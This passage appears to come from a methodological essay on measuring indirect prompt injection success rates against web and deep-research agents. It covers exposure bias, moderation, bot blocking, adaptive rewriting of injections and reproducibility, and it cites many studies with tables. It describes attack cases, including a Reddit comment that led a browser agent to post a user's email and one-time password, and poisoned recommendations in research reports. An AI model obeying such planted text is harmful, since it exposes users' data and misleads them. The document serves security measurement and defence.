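
A scoring program that checks only whether the attacker's goal was achieved records a failed attack whether the agent ignored the planted comment or never received it.

### Unseen text counted as resistance

Suppose a researcher starts 200 runs on the grinder thread. In 80 of them the agent never receives the comment, because a moderator deleted it, the page changed or the forum blocked the agent. The attack succeeds in 24 of the other 120. The end-to-end ASR is 24 out of 200, or 12%, and the conditional ASR is 24 out of 120, or 20%.

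The agent resisted 96 attacks, and in another 80 runs it never encountered one. Counting both groups as resistance gives a rate of 88%, which overstates how often the agent resisted.

The data can't show exactly how often the attack would have succeeded if the agent had read the comment every time, but they do set limits. If the agent would have ignored the comment in all 80 missing runs, the total stays at 24 successes, or 12%. If it would have obeyed in all 80, the total is 104, or 52%. In general, with n runs, s successes and u runs without exposure, the ASR under full exposure lies between:

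s / n and (s + u) / n

The distance between these bounds is u / n, the share of runs without exposure. Adding runs in the same proportions doesn't narrow it, so 2,000 runs would still give bounds of 12% and 52%. Chance error separately leaves the conditional ASR between about 14% and 28% with 120 exposures, and more runs would narrow that range.

Reading the 12% as the agent's susceptibility assumes that the agent would have resisted in every missing run. Using the 20% assumes that it would have complied at the same rate as in the other runs. A researcher who can justify a looser assumption can calculate narrower bounds. If the agent would have complied in the missing runs at between half and double the 20% rate, the ASR under full exposure is between 16% and 28%.

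Missing exposures can also make a success rate of zero look more certain than it is. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates encounters with the planted text from resistance to it, with 20 trials per condition. In one condition, Claude Haiku encountered the text in 11 trials and never obeyed it. That result is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 24%. Counting all 20 trials as resistance would lower that limit to about 14%, even though the model never encountered the text in nine of them.

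In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini encountered the injected text in 90% to 95% of trials, regardless of the wording. The ASR ranged from 25% to 75% across wordings, and nearly all of that variation must have come from how often the model complied after encountering the text. Raw ASR is a fair basis for comparison when exposure is this high and consistent.

Even when testers know that the planted text reached the agent, they may not know how the agent dealt with it. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent and scores them by two methods. By one method, the attack fully succeeded in 5.6% of runs and partly in 2.0%, and the agent openly refused in 68.4%. In another 21.6%, the planted content reached the model but the run met neither standard for success. An open refusal is good evidence that the agent noticed the instruction and rejected it.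 The paper recommends reviewing the 21.6%, which may include runs in which the agent overlooked the instruction. The other method put partial success at 7.3%. For the same runs and exposures, the combined rate of full and partial success was 7.6% by the first method and 12.6% by the second.

### Errors that look like resistance

An agent can also fail because the page is too long for it. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found on the web and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

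| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The model produced no usable summary in about a quarter of the trials with the raw response, which looks by far the safest format if judged by the middle column alone. The HTML and raw versions were often longer than a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating these failures as resistance.

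The errors explain only a little of the difference between formats. Leaving out the failed trials raises the success rate from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses. This correction assumes that models would have followed injections as often in the failed trials as in the others. They might have followed them more often, because the small models had the most trouble with long pages and also followed the most injections, 8.0% in plain text. But even if models had followed the injection in 8% of the failed trials, the rates would be 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, still below the 3.9% for plain text.

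Plain text is therefore probably riskier, as the researchers conclude. They attribute this to the loss of markup that shows a model an instruction was hidden from human readers. In these tests, a model wrote summaries rather than performing tasks as a browser agent, but a very long forum thread could cause the same kind of error in an agent.

### When the exposed runs are unusual

If blocked sites differ from reachable ones, even the conditional ASR is biased as an estimate for all of them.

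Suppose the 200 runs are split evenly between two forums. An open forum gives the agent the comment in all 100 runs, and a protected forum gives it the comment in only 20. The same conditional ASR could then arise in either of these ways:

| | Agent complies more on the protected forum | Agent complies more on the open forum |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the open forum (100 exposures) | 16 | 22 |
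| Successes on the protected forum (20 exposures) | 8 | 2 |
| Conditional ASR | 20% | 20% |
| ASR if every run had exposure | 28% | 16% |

The open forum hosted half of the runs but five sixths of the exposures, so the conditional ASR mostly reflects that forum. The researcher can correct this by calculating a rate for each forum and averaging the two. The correction works if the 20 exposures on the protected forum are typical of that forum, but 20 is a small sample. If the protected forum had blocked every run, it would have no rate to average, and the researcher could only report the bounds.

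Agents may obey injections more often on a forum that blocks bots if they trust it, which is how Li and colleagues explained their refrigerator results. But such a forum may also moderate strictly and leave only bland injections that few agents obey.

Testers can avoid the problem by forcing exposure, as in the OpenClaw study. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. It replayed each run on the model under test, starting where outside content could enter, with an injection in place. However, the model continues from steps that another agent may have taken, and the report warns that this can cause unexpected behavior. The model might never have reached that situation by itself. The program that wrote the injections had also trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing results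 across models.

Unless a test forces exposure, conditional ASR depends on records of when the agent saw the planted text, and these may be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 24,000 runs from an agent safety test. They could recover the first exposure in 96.65% of cases when the planted text came in a response from an online service, but in only 69.31% when it came through local files, memory or tool descriptions.

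Suppose each of these two routes produces 100 exposures and 20 successes, so the agent is equally susceptible to both. A tester who divides the successes by the recovered exposures gets 21% for service responses and 29% for the other route, only because the logs are missing more of the other route's exposures.

In the same data, service responses carried the injected text in 84.9% of the successful attacks and 84.6% of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the test, and is not evidence that service responses are the more dangerous route.

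### Rankings that reverse

The logged-in and logged-out agents showed that unequal exposure can put two agents in the wrong order. Another invented pair shows when this happens:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 90% | 40% |
| Compliance in runs with exposure | 30% | 50% |
| End-to-end ASR | 27% | 20% |
| Bounds on the ASR under full exposure | 27% to 37% | 20% to 80% |

The order reverses because X was exposed to the injection 2.25 times as often as Y (90 / 40), while Y complied only about 1.67 times as often as X when exposed (50 / 30). Since the bounds overlap, even the claim that Y is more susceptible depends on the assumption that the missing 60% of Y's runs are similar to the rest.

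A real example is WARP, an attack that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. It targets deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. The attacker adds a short recommendation for an invented product or restaurant to a page that these agents often use, such as a Reddit thread. The attack succeeds if the agent's report names the invented item. This is less harmful than stealing card details, and the planted text is closer to an advertisement than to a command.

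The researchers put a program between each agent and the search engine instead of posting anything on the web. If a real search returned the target page, the program added the planted text to the result before passing it to the agent. Otherwise, it changed nothing. In the main experiment, it added about 13 words to the excerpt of about 25 words shown with the result.

Whether the agent found the page therefore depended on live search results, but the text was certain to survive because no moderator could delete it. Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test survival. If only 70% of such comments lasted, as in the grinder example, each system's overall success rate would fall by about 30%.

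The tests covered three open systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small model. A second experiment added about 130 words to the ends of full Reddit threads and targeted three pages per topic instead of one.

| Experiment and system | Exposure | Item named, all runs | Item named, runs with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt, one page: Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Excerpt, one page: STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
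| Excerpt, one page: OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Full thread, three pages: Co-STORM | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| Full thread, three pages: STORM | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Full thread, three pages: OmniThink | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

With excerpts, STORM named the invented item more often overall, but Co-STORM named it two points more often after exposure, a gap that could be due to chance. The reversal is much clearer with full threads, where STORM's rate was 12 points higher than Co-STORM's overall but 12 points lower after exposure. Co-STORM and OmniThink had almost the same overall rate, although they treated the text very differently.

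Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the main obstacle to the attack. That holds for citations, since Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the text. It is less true for getting Co-STORM to name the item, which they treat as the attacker's main goal. Out of 100 Co-STORM runs with excerpts, about 39 didn't receive the text, and another 30 received it but didn't name the item.

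The conditional rates also depend on which topics produced exposures. After exposure, Co-STORM named the item in 89% of reports about brunch but 14% of those comparing products. It had no exposures on two topics about dietary supplements, so its conditional rate of 50.6% excludes them. In a later experiment with 460 other questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM had 99 exposures and recommended an invented compound 46 times, which is 10% of all runs and 46% of those with exposure. Because 46% is close to 50.6%, the missing topics may not have distorted the earlier rate much.

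A conditional rate can change when exposure rises, as OmniThink's did. When the researchers targeted a whole subreddit instead of one page, OmniThink's exposure rose from 57.4% to 86.4%, but its overall rate fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.0%. If 37.8% of the exposed reports had still named the item, the overall rate would have reached about 33%. The additional pages may have been less relevant to the questions, or the planted text on them less convincing.

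It is also hard to tell from a drop in exposure how many fewer attacks would succeed. *SearchInject* (2026) describes a defense that removes suspicious pages from search results. The planted text appeared among the top five results in all 104 test cases without the defense and in only 21 with it. But no attack was confirmed to succeed even without the defense, so the experiment can't show whether the defense prevents successful attacks.

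### Exposure in a simulated world

Many injections can fail to reach the agent even without moderation or blocking. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models in a simulated world of nine apps, including email, payments and shopping. They planted several hazards in each task, including an injection in a record that someone other than the user could have written, such as an email or a product listing. A program checked whether the injected text appeared in what the agent received.

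The injection reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs, and agents followed it in 20.4% of the runs where it reached them. In runs where it didn't, they took the same action only 0.2% of the time, so the injection almost certainly caused nearly all of the successes.

The baseline isn't always this low. In another hazard, one of the user's contacts sent a message asking for a change to the task. Agents made the change in 47.6% of the runs in which they received the message and in 7.1% of the runs in which they didn't.

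The world had no moderators or bot filters, and for most tasks the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages. Even so, agents missed the injection in nearly half the runs because they looked elsewhere. The table gives results for some of the models.

| Model | Injection reached the agent | Followed, all runs | Followed, runs with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 0% | 0% |
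| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 11% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 47% | 16% | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 13% | 31% |
| Average of all 16 | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |

When exposed to an injection, Qwen3 235B followed it much more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Over all runs, however, Gemini looks slightly more susceptible because Qwen found fewer of the injections.

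Models that completed more of the ordinary tasks also encountered more injections (correlation 0.95). An end-to-end ASR therefore tends to make weak agents look too resistant compared with strong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both received the injected text in about 70% of their runs, so their near-zero rates are good evidence that they resist these particular injections.

Selection bias could still affect the comparison between Gemini and Qwen, because Gemini received the injection in many runs where Qwen didn't, and those runs may have involved harder tasks or different apps. The bounds are 14% to 39% for Gemini and 13% to 73% for Qwen. Lia and Dipta recommend measuring exposure and response separately. Limiting the comparison of response rates to tasks where both models received the injection would make it fairer still.

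### Between exposure and success

Agents often start to follow an injection without finishing the attacker's task, as they did in the tests by Evtimov and colleagues. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both stages on nine self-hosted imitations of sites such as GitHub and Walmart, with agents running on eight models. Their planted content usually includes a button or link to a page with further instructions. They recorded engagement, meaning a click on the planted element, and checked separately whether the attacker's goal had been achieved when the run ended.

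Agents clicked 52.4% of malicious pop-ups, but the attacks succeeded in only 17.1% of runs. For false warnings placed beside the normal page, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. Someone who sees only an attack success rate of 17% could therefore miss that agents take the attacker's first step about half the time. If an agent fails afterwards only because it gets lost, better navigation could make the agent easier to attack.

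Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with the planted elements in an average of 1.9% of runs. That rate alone doesn't distinguish runs where it ignored the elements from runs where it never noticed them.

To find the completion rate after a click, a tester has to count the successes in the runs that had one. Dividing the 17.1% success rate by the 52.4% click rate gives about a third, but that equals the completion rate only if no attack can succeed without a click. With injections in ordinary page text, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked the planted link, yet the attack succeeded in 2.2% of runs.

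The headline ASR of 20.36% isn't comparable with rates for indirect prompt injection either, because it includes attacks added directly to the user's instruction, which always reach the agent. These direct attacks succeeded in 31.5% of runs, compared with 13.9% to 17.8% for the four kinds of attack planted in pages. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the direct attacks succeeded 39.8% of the time and the planted ones at most 2.3%.

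### When the measured rate is too high

Runs without exposure to the injection lower the end-to-end ASR, but blocking and ordinary failures can also raise a measured rate. This is clearest when testers count every failure of the user's task as a successful disruption. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents failed 38.1% of tasks without any attack and 55.6% of the same tasks under attack. A tester with no baseline would report a disruption rate of 55.6%, although the attacks raised the failure rate by only 17.5 percentage points.

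On a live site, blocking would inflate this score further. If a forum blocked one visit in five and the agents failed 38.1% of the remaining tasks, about half of all tasks would fail without any injection. The blocking rate here is hypothetical, but the baseline failures were measured, so this upward bias is well demonstrated.

Excluding blocked sites also inflates the success rate if the tester still presents the result as covering all sites. In the example with 200 runs, dropping the 80 runs without exposure raises the rate from 12% to 20%. Something similar may have happened in the WARP results. Zhang and colleagues used 176 questions, but no whole number out of 176 gives an exposure rate of 60.6%, so they probably left some questions out of the calculation. If those questions had no suitable page to alter, the attack's success rate over all 176 would be lower than 30.7%.

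The idea that the sites left after exclusions are easier targets is only a conjecture. Sites without bot protection may also have fewer moderators and more planted text, but the example of the two forums shows that the bias could go either way. Testing this would require comparing compliance on protected and unprotected sites while ensuring that the agent sees the planted text on both.

Blocking may also make an injection more persuasive by changing what the agent reads. Reddit refuses the simple page requests that the three deep-research systems make, so they normally receive only the search excerpt. Thirteen planted words make up a large part of such a short text. With three pages targeted per topic in both experiments, the systems named the invented item in 42% to 62% of exposed runs with excerpts, compared with 30% to 53% with full threads. Each system's rate was 9 to 12 percentage points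 higher with excerpts.

This is only a partial demonstration. The researchers put the planted words in the excerpt themselves, whereas a real search engine might choose a different part of the thread. The planted text was also ten times as long in the full threads, so the two experiments differ in more than the amount of surrounding text.

Finally, a blocked agent may go somewhere less protected. If a large coffee forum refuses to let it in, it might turn to a small blog where an injection has stayed up for a year. Blocking on the forum would then increase the number of successful attacks elsewhere. This is a plausible conjecture, but the nearest evidence points weakly against it. When Zhang and colleagues removed Reddit and seven other platforms from Co-STORM's search results, the system made no extra searches to replace them, and the average number of pages it used per question fell from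 12.5 to 10.2. But Co-STORM never encountered a refusal, because the researchers filtered its results before it received them. A browser agent that reaches a block page still has to finish its task, and may be more likely to try another site.

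## Whether moderation and blocking count as protection

If a moderator deletes the grinder comment before an agent arrives, or the forum blocks the agent, the comment can't harm the user. Neither can happen in a typical self-hosted test, so these tests may make browser agents look more dangerous than they are.

### The argument that self-hosted tests overstate the danger

The argument runs as follows:

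1. An attack through a public website can succeed only if the planted text survives and the agent reaches it.
2. On real websites, one or the other often fails.
3. Self-hosted tests take both for granted.
4. So the ASRs from self-hosted tests are higher than the real risk.

Almost by definition, a prompt injection can work only if its text survives and the agent reaches it. The exception is that stored copies of a comment can remain after the comment is deleted.

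The claim about self-hosted tests holds for WASP, whose test program sends the agent straight to the page with the injection. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which adapts WASP, the injection is written directly into the Reddit copy's database, in the body of the post that the agent has to work on. Other self-hosted tests guarantee less. In Lia and Dipta's simulated world, agents missed nearly half of the injections.

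There is weaker evidence that moderators often remove injected text or that bot filters often block agents. Moderators removed under 2% of ordinary Reddit comments in a week, and many consumer agents get past common bot filters. Removal is probably frequent for a new account on a strict forum but not for an old account on a quiet one.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if agents also comply about as often on the real site as on the copy. In the grinder example, 378 of 1,000 runs had exposure, so the live ASR would be lower than the self-hosted one unless agents complied more than 2.6 times as often on the live site. If the copy gave an ASR of 15%, for instance, agents on the live site would have to obey 40% of the comments they read to match it.

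Compliance can vary by about that much between sites. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested an undefended agent with several models on both WASP sites. Depending on the model, the planted text diverted the agent in 36.1% to 61.1% of cases on the Reddit copy and 14.6% to 29.2% on the GitLab copy. These figures are rough because each model faced only 36 Reddit cases and 48 GitLab cases. Neither site had moderators or bot filters, so something else caused the gap.

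WASP also differs from real conditions in both directions. Its standard injections mention the user's task, which a real attacker may not know. When Evtimov and colleagues used general wording instead, the share of cases in which the injection diverted the agent fell from 50% to 32% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o. An attacker posting in a thread about grinders can guess the task fairly well, unlike one posting in a general forum.

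WASP's injections, however, are fixed, and *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that they succeed too rarely to test a defense rigorously. Its own tests replace the injections with scripts that carry out the attacker's steps directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent.

Weak agents can also make the danger look smaller. In the original WASP tests, OpenAI's o1 was the most capable model at finishing what it started, and it completed the attacker's goal in 16.7% of cases, while the others reached at most 6%. Evtimov and colleagues call the low rates "security through incompetence". *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* warns that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it takes too much work.

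Like this incompetence, moderation and blocking lower the attack success rate without making the agent any better at recognizing attacks, so they protect it only while they remain in place.

Finally, an ASR from a live or self-hosted test measures only how often attacks succeed per run, while risk also depends on how many people attack and what they want. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed across all their sources, 13 were meant to extract data, 4,093 to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted content, and 3,096 to identify bots.

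The argument therefore supports only the claim that ASR is higher in a test that guarantees exposure than on a site where some exposures fail, when the agent, the text and the compliance rate are the same.

### Attackers choose where to post

A researcher may want the average survival rate of injections across many forums, but an attacker needs only one place where the injection stays up. The attacker can repost a deleted comment, pick a forum with few moderators, or put the injection on their own website.

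Zhang and colleagues expect that attackers would have to repost in strictly moderated communities, while text on niche forums and personal blogs may last longer. False content can also go unnoticed on well-known sites for years. They cite an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered for over a decade. The case shows how long plausible text can survive when nobody has a reason to doubt it, although a hoax article isn't an injection.

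The main reply is that places with little moderation often have few visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, with injections concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. Site operators planted most of these injections, however, so the pattern is weak evidence of where attackers would post. Attackers who use their own sites face no moderation, but they have to bring agents there, and the agents may trust those sites less. In the refrigerator tests, the card theft failed every time the agent started from a direct link.

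A planted comment may reach many agents on a busy page even if it stays up only briefly. If 2,400 agents open a popular thread each day, a comment that lasts one hour reaches about 100 of them. On a quiet thread with three agent visits a day, a comment has to last more than a month to reach as many.

A live test could easily distort this comparison. If a researcher sends one agent to each thread every day for 30 days, the comment on the busy thread will be present for at most one run, while the comment on the quiet thread will be present for all 30. The quiet thread would seem far more dangerous, although the two comments reach about the same number of users' agents.

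Busy threads also have more human readers who can report a comment, so removal may be faster there. It is unknown whether faster removal fully offsets the larger number of agent visits. Spam filters can recognize copies, which also limits reposting.

### Blocking also stops the user's task

Evtimov and colleagues point out that an agent could achieve perfect security by ignoring the user and stopping at once. They therefore report how many user tasks the agent completes under attack as well as the attack success rate. Tests affected by bot blocking should also report both, because a blocked agent can likewise avoid an attack without completing the user's task.

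Suppose 1,000 agents try to open the grinder thread, and the attack succeeds on 10% of those that get in.

| What the site does | Agents that can use the thread | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Blocks 80% of agents | 200 | 20 |
| Deletes the comment first | 1,000 | 0 |

Blocking prevents 80 attacks, but it also stops 800 errands, and each agent that gets in faces the same 10% risk as before. Deleting the comment prevents the attacks without stopping any errands. Moderation therefore protects selectively, at least when moderators delete few genuine comments.

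A filter on the agent's side falls between these cases. *BrowseSafe++* describes a detector that checks each page before the agent reads it. The detector blocked 94.5% of pages with known injections and 6.9% of clean pages. The agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%.

Even unselective blocking protects a user during a given visit, since an agent that never opens the thread won't give away card details there. But the agent may then try a less protected site.

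The forum may also stop blocking some agents. If it began to admit approved agents, and this raised an agent's access from 20% to 100%, that agent's end-to-end ASR would rise fivefold while the agent and the comment stayed the same. How often approval schemes will raise ASR is conjecture. They could even make agents safer, because a site that recognizes an agent could leave suspicious comments out of the pages it sends. In either case, a low ASR that depends on blocking is a poor predictor of future ASR.

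### Fixed text and adapted text

Live tests usually try few wordings of an injection, because each new wording means another post in a real community. *BrowseSafe++* shows how much this can matter. Its 32,187 attacked pages contain injections from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, most of them at Perplexity, kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy.

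Of these pages, 4,925 came from forums, so some injections on forums last long enough for an agent to read them. We can't calculate a survival rate from this count, because it leaves out injections that moderators deleted before the agent arrived.

To test adaptation, the researchers chose 1,024 tasks and ran seven agents in a sandbox. The first attempt on each task used the original injection. If it failed, one language model examined what the agent had done and another revised the injection. The researchers then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded at least once.

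| Agent's model | Original text | Adapted text, all goals | Adapted, goal is to change the answer | Adapted, goal is to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
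| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Most of the early rise in these figures must come from the revisions to the text, not the extra attempts alone. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack succeeded on 4.00% of tasks at the first attempt and on 78.91% within eight. Eight independent attempts with the original text would have succeeded on at most 28% of tasks.

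*IterInject* (2026) found a similar pattern with four other models, each tested on 248 cases. Attacks succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases (64%), compared with 19 (about 2%) for the starting text alone.

The adapted rates aren't forecasts for a live site. A task counts as a success if any of the 64 attempts worked, so the final text might work only sometimes on later visits. The program that revised the text also received a detailed account of each failure, which an attacker who posts a forum comment and waits would not have.

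But an attacker can build a private copy of the thread, test versions of the text on it with the same commercial agent, and post only the one that works. Moderators would then see one comment instead of 64. It isn't clear whether that comment would be as likely to survive moderation as an ordinary one, since wording that works on the agent may look odd to people.

A live test with one or two fixed comments is therefore closer to the table's "original text" column. If it finds an ASR of 1%, that is evidence about those comments, but a patient attacker's success rate could be many times higher. A self-hosted test with fixed text guarantees that the agent sees the injection, but it may understate the danger for the same reason.

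### Whether moderators can learn to recognize injections

Fewer injections could survive as moderators become familiar with them, which would strengthen the case that self-hosted tests overstate the danger. After an early version of the work by Zhang and colleagues became public, some moderators of medical supplement communities reported similar attacks and have already changed their practices.

Much of the known injection text should be easy to catch, because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections. However, they searched for known phrases, so their sample contains familiar wording.

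Planted recommendations are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 ordinary excerpts from user posts with 300 that contained planted text, using three automatic measures of how predictable the words were. Comparing one excerpt of each kind on these measures would identify the planted one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The planted text was more fluent than the ordinary posts, so a filter that removed odd-sounding posts would mostly remove genuine ones.

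False alarms are also a problem because injections are presumably rare. On HTML pages, the detector in *BrowseSafe++* flagged 1.35% of clean pages, while GPT-6 Astra flagged 14.3% on the same task. If 10 pages out of 10,000 contained injections, a rate of 1.35% would leave volunteer moderators to sort through about 135 false alarms and at most 10 real finds.

Attackers can also revise their injections, and the same detector that stopped 94.5% of pages with the original injections did much worse against revised ones. After 64 attempts, attacks succeeded on 84.18% of tasks with the detector and 93.55% without it. The detector did slow the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. If human moderators have a similar effect, they may help mainly by making attacks take more effort, especially if they ban accounts after a few failures.

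### How small rates add up

Even a very low ASR can matter if many agents meet an injection. If each encounter succeeds with probability p and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an injection succeeds in 1% of encounters, the chance of at least one success in 300 encounters is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). If moderation and blocking lowered the rate to 0.4%, an attacker would need about 750 encounters for the same chance. That would take longer, but a popular agent might reach that number in a day.

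*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which helped them improve their attempts.

The calculation relies on independence, which encounters with a single post don't have. If a moderator deletes the post, every later encounter fails. If its wording happens to work on a certain agent, it will probably work on that agent again. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one post in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success depends on how the 300 encounters are spread:

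| Spread of the encounters | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 posts, one agent each | 95% | 3 |
| 30 posts, 10 agents each | 26% | 3 |
| One post, 300 agents | 1% | 3 |

With a single post, there is a 99% chance that no users are harmed and a 1% chance that all 300 are. The expected number of victims is the same in every row, so it is safer to report than the chance of at least one victim.

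Repeated encounters with one agent aren't independent either. In *BrowseSafe++*, the original text succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks. If every attempt on every task had an independent 2.05% chance, 64 attempts would succeed on 73% of tasks. They succeeded on only 31%, even though the attacker kept revising the text in response to failures. On many tasks, the agent evidently resisted however often the attacker tried.

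Switching to another agent may not make the encounters independent. Attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 tasks, about 90% of the tasks on which they succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. If the results had been independent at the same success rates, attacks would have succeeded against all seven on only about 127 tasks. Each agent had its own version of the text, so this overlap shows that the agents share a weakness to certain tasks and goals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that the same text can also work against different models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models succeeded against others 44% to 81% of the time.

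### Which quantity suits which decision

To compare models, researchers should use conditional ASR on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts to adapt the injected text to each model. Testing only fixed text can rank the models incorrectly. The original injections succeeded more than three times as often against Claude Sonnet 5 as against Kimi K2, but adapted ones succeeded three times as often against Kimi K2. The comparison should exclude moderation and blocking because they are properties of the site, not the model.

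Moderation and blocking count as protection in an estimate of harm to users, provided that the site treats users' agents as it treated the researcher's. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of agent visits to pages with planted injections, multiplied by the end-to-end ASR for those visits. A live test can estimate the ASR but not the number of visits, because the researcher planted the text and sent the agent to find it. An estimate should also separate misleading answers from stolen data or unwanted purchases. For Claude Sonnet 5, adapted attacks changed the answer about five times as often as they changed anything else.

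Attack success rate (ASR) is the wrong measure of a platform's moderation because it would fall if users switched to better agents, even if the moderators did nothing. More useful figures are how long planted comments stay public, how many agents open the page in that time, and how many genuine comments the moderators delete by mistake. A platform that relies on bot blocking should also report how many legitimate agent tasks the blocking stops.

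## Repeating a live test and separating the causes

Suppose a researcher tests an agent on the grinder thread in March and gets an end-to-end ASR of 15%. Another researcher repeats the test in April and gets 5%. The agent may have become more resistant, but moderators may also have deleted the comment on the second day, or the forum may have started to block the agent. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Readers can't separate these causes from the two percentages alone.

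### Three ways to check a result

"Reproducing" a result can mean rerunning the same test, reanalyzing its saved records, or testing the same claim on new pages. The April researcher reran the test with the same agent and the same comment. She could instead have checked the March logs to see whether 15% of the runs succeeded, or planted a similar comment in a thread about kettles on another forum.

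Reanalysis can uncover a counting mistake but can't show whether the result would occur again. A rerun can, as long as little has changed in the meantime. Testing on new pages can show whether the result holds beyond one thread, although a different ASR there wouldn't make the March figure wrong.

| | After a week | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Often possible, if the comment is still up | Approximate, because the page or the agent has probably changed | Rarely possible with a commercial agent |
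| Reanalyze saved records | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Test the claim on new pages | Possible | Possible | Possible, but usually with a newer agent |

The entries for reruns are rough judgments. Most removals on Reddit happen in the first week, so a comment that lasts a week has a fair chance of lasting the month, though it may have moved to the second page of the thread by then. It is often harder to keep the agent the same between runs than to keep the comment the same.

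Researchers can reanalyze a test long after it was run, but only if the first researcher saved and shared the records. Of the 81 web-measurement papers that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed, 51% released the program that visited the sites and only 28% released the data it collected. About half gave the dates of the visits, and another 14% gave only a vague period. Without a date, nobody can tell which version of a site or browser produced a result.

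### Changes in the agent

A company can change or withdraw its agent at any time. MultiOn, a commercial web agent, was no longer running by the time Li and colleagues recorded success rates, so their results cover other agents.

Perplexity's browser agent Comet changed several times within a month. In the summer of 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that Comet obeyed instructions in a Reddit comment when a user asked it to summarize the page. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how the comment made Comet look up the user's email address, fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox, and post both as a reply on Reddit. They also give the dates of each fix and retest:

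| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25 | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| July 27 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and makes a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave retests Comet and finds the fix incomplete |
| August 11 | Brave gives Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
| August 13 | Brave tests again, and the flaw appears to be fixed |
| August 20 | Brave publishes its report |
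| Later | Brave finds that Comet is still open to this kind of attack and reports it again |

A researcher who ran one test a day from July 20 to August 18 would have tested at least three versions of Comet, and the average attack success rate would not describe any of them. A rerun two days after the discovery could have produced a different result.

The August 13 test also shows that one successful retest proves little. Chaikin and Sahib don't say how many attempts that test involved or how the later tests differed from it. A fix may block one wording of an injection but not others, so a retest should include new wordings as well as the original.

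A developer may replace an agent's language model without changing the agent's name. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites Anthropic's own browser injection tests, in which the ASR was 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6. If a browser agent switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between March and April, its ASR could fall sharply even if the forum stayed the same.

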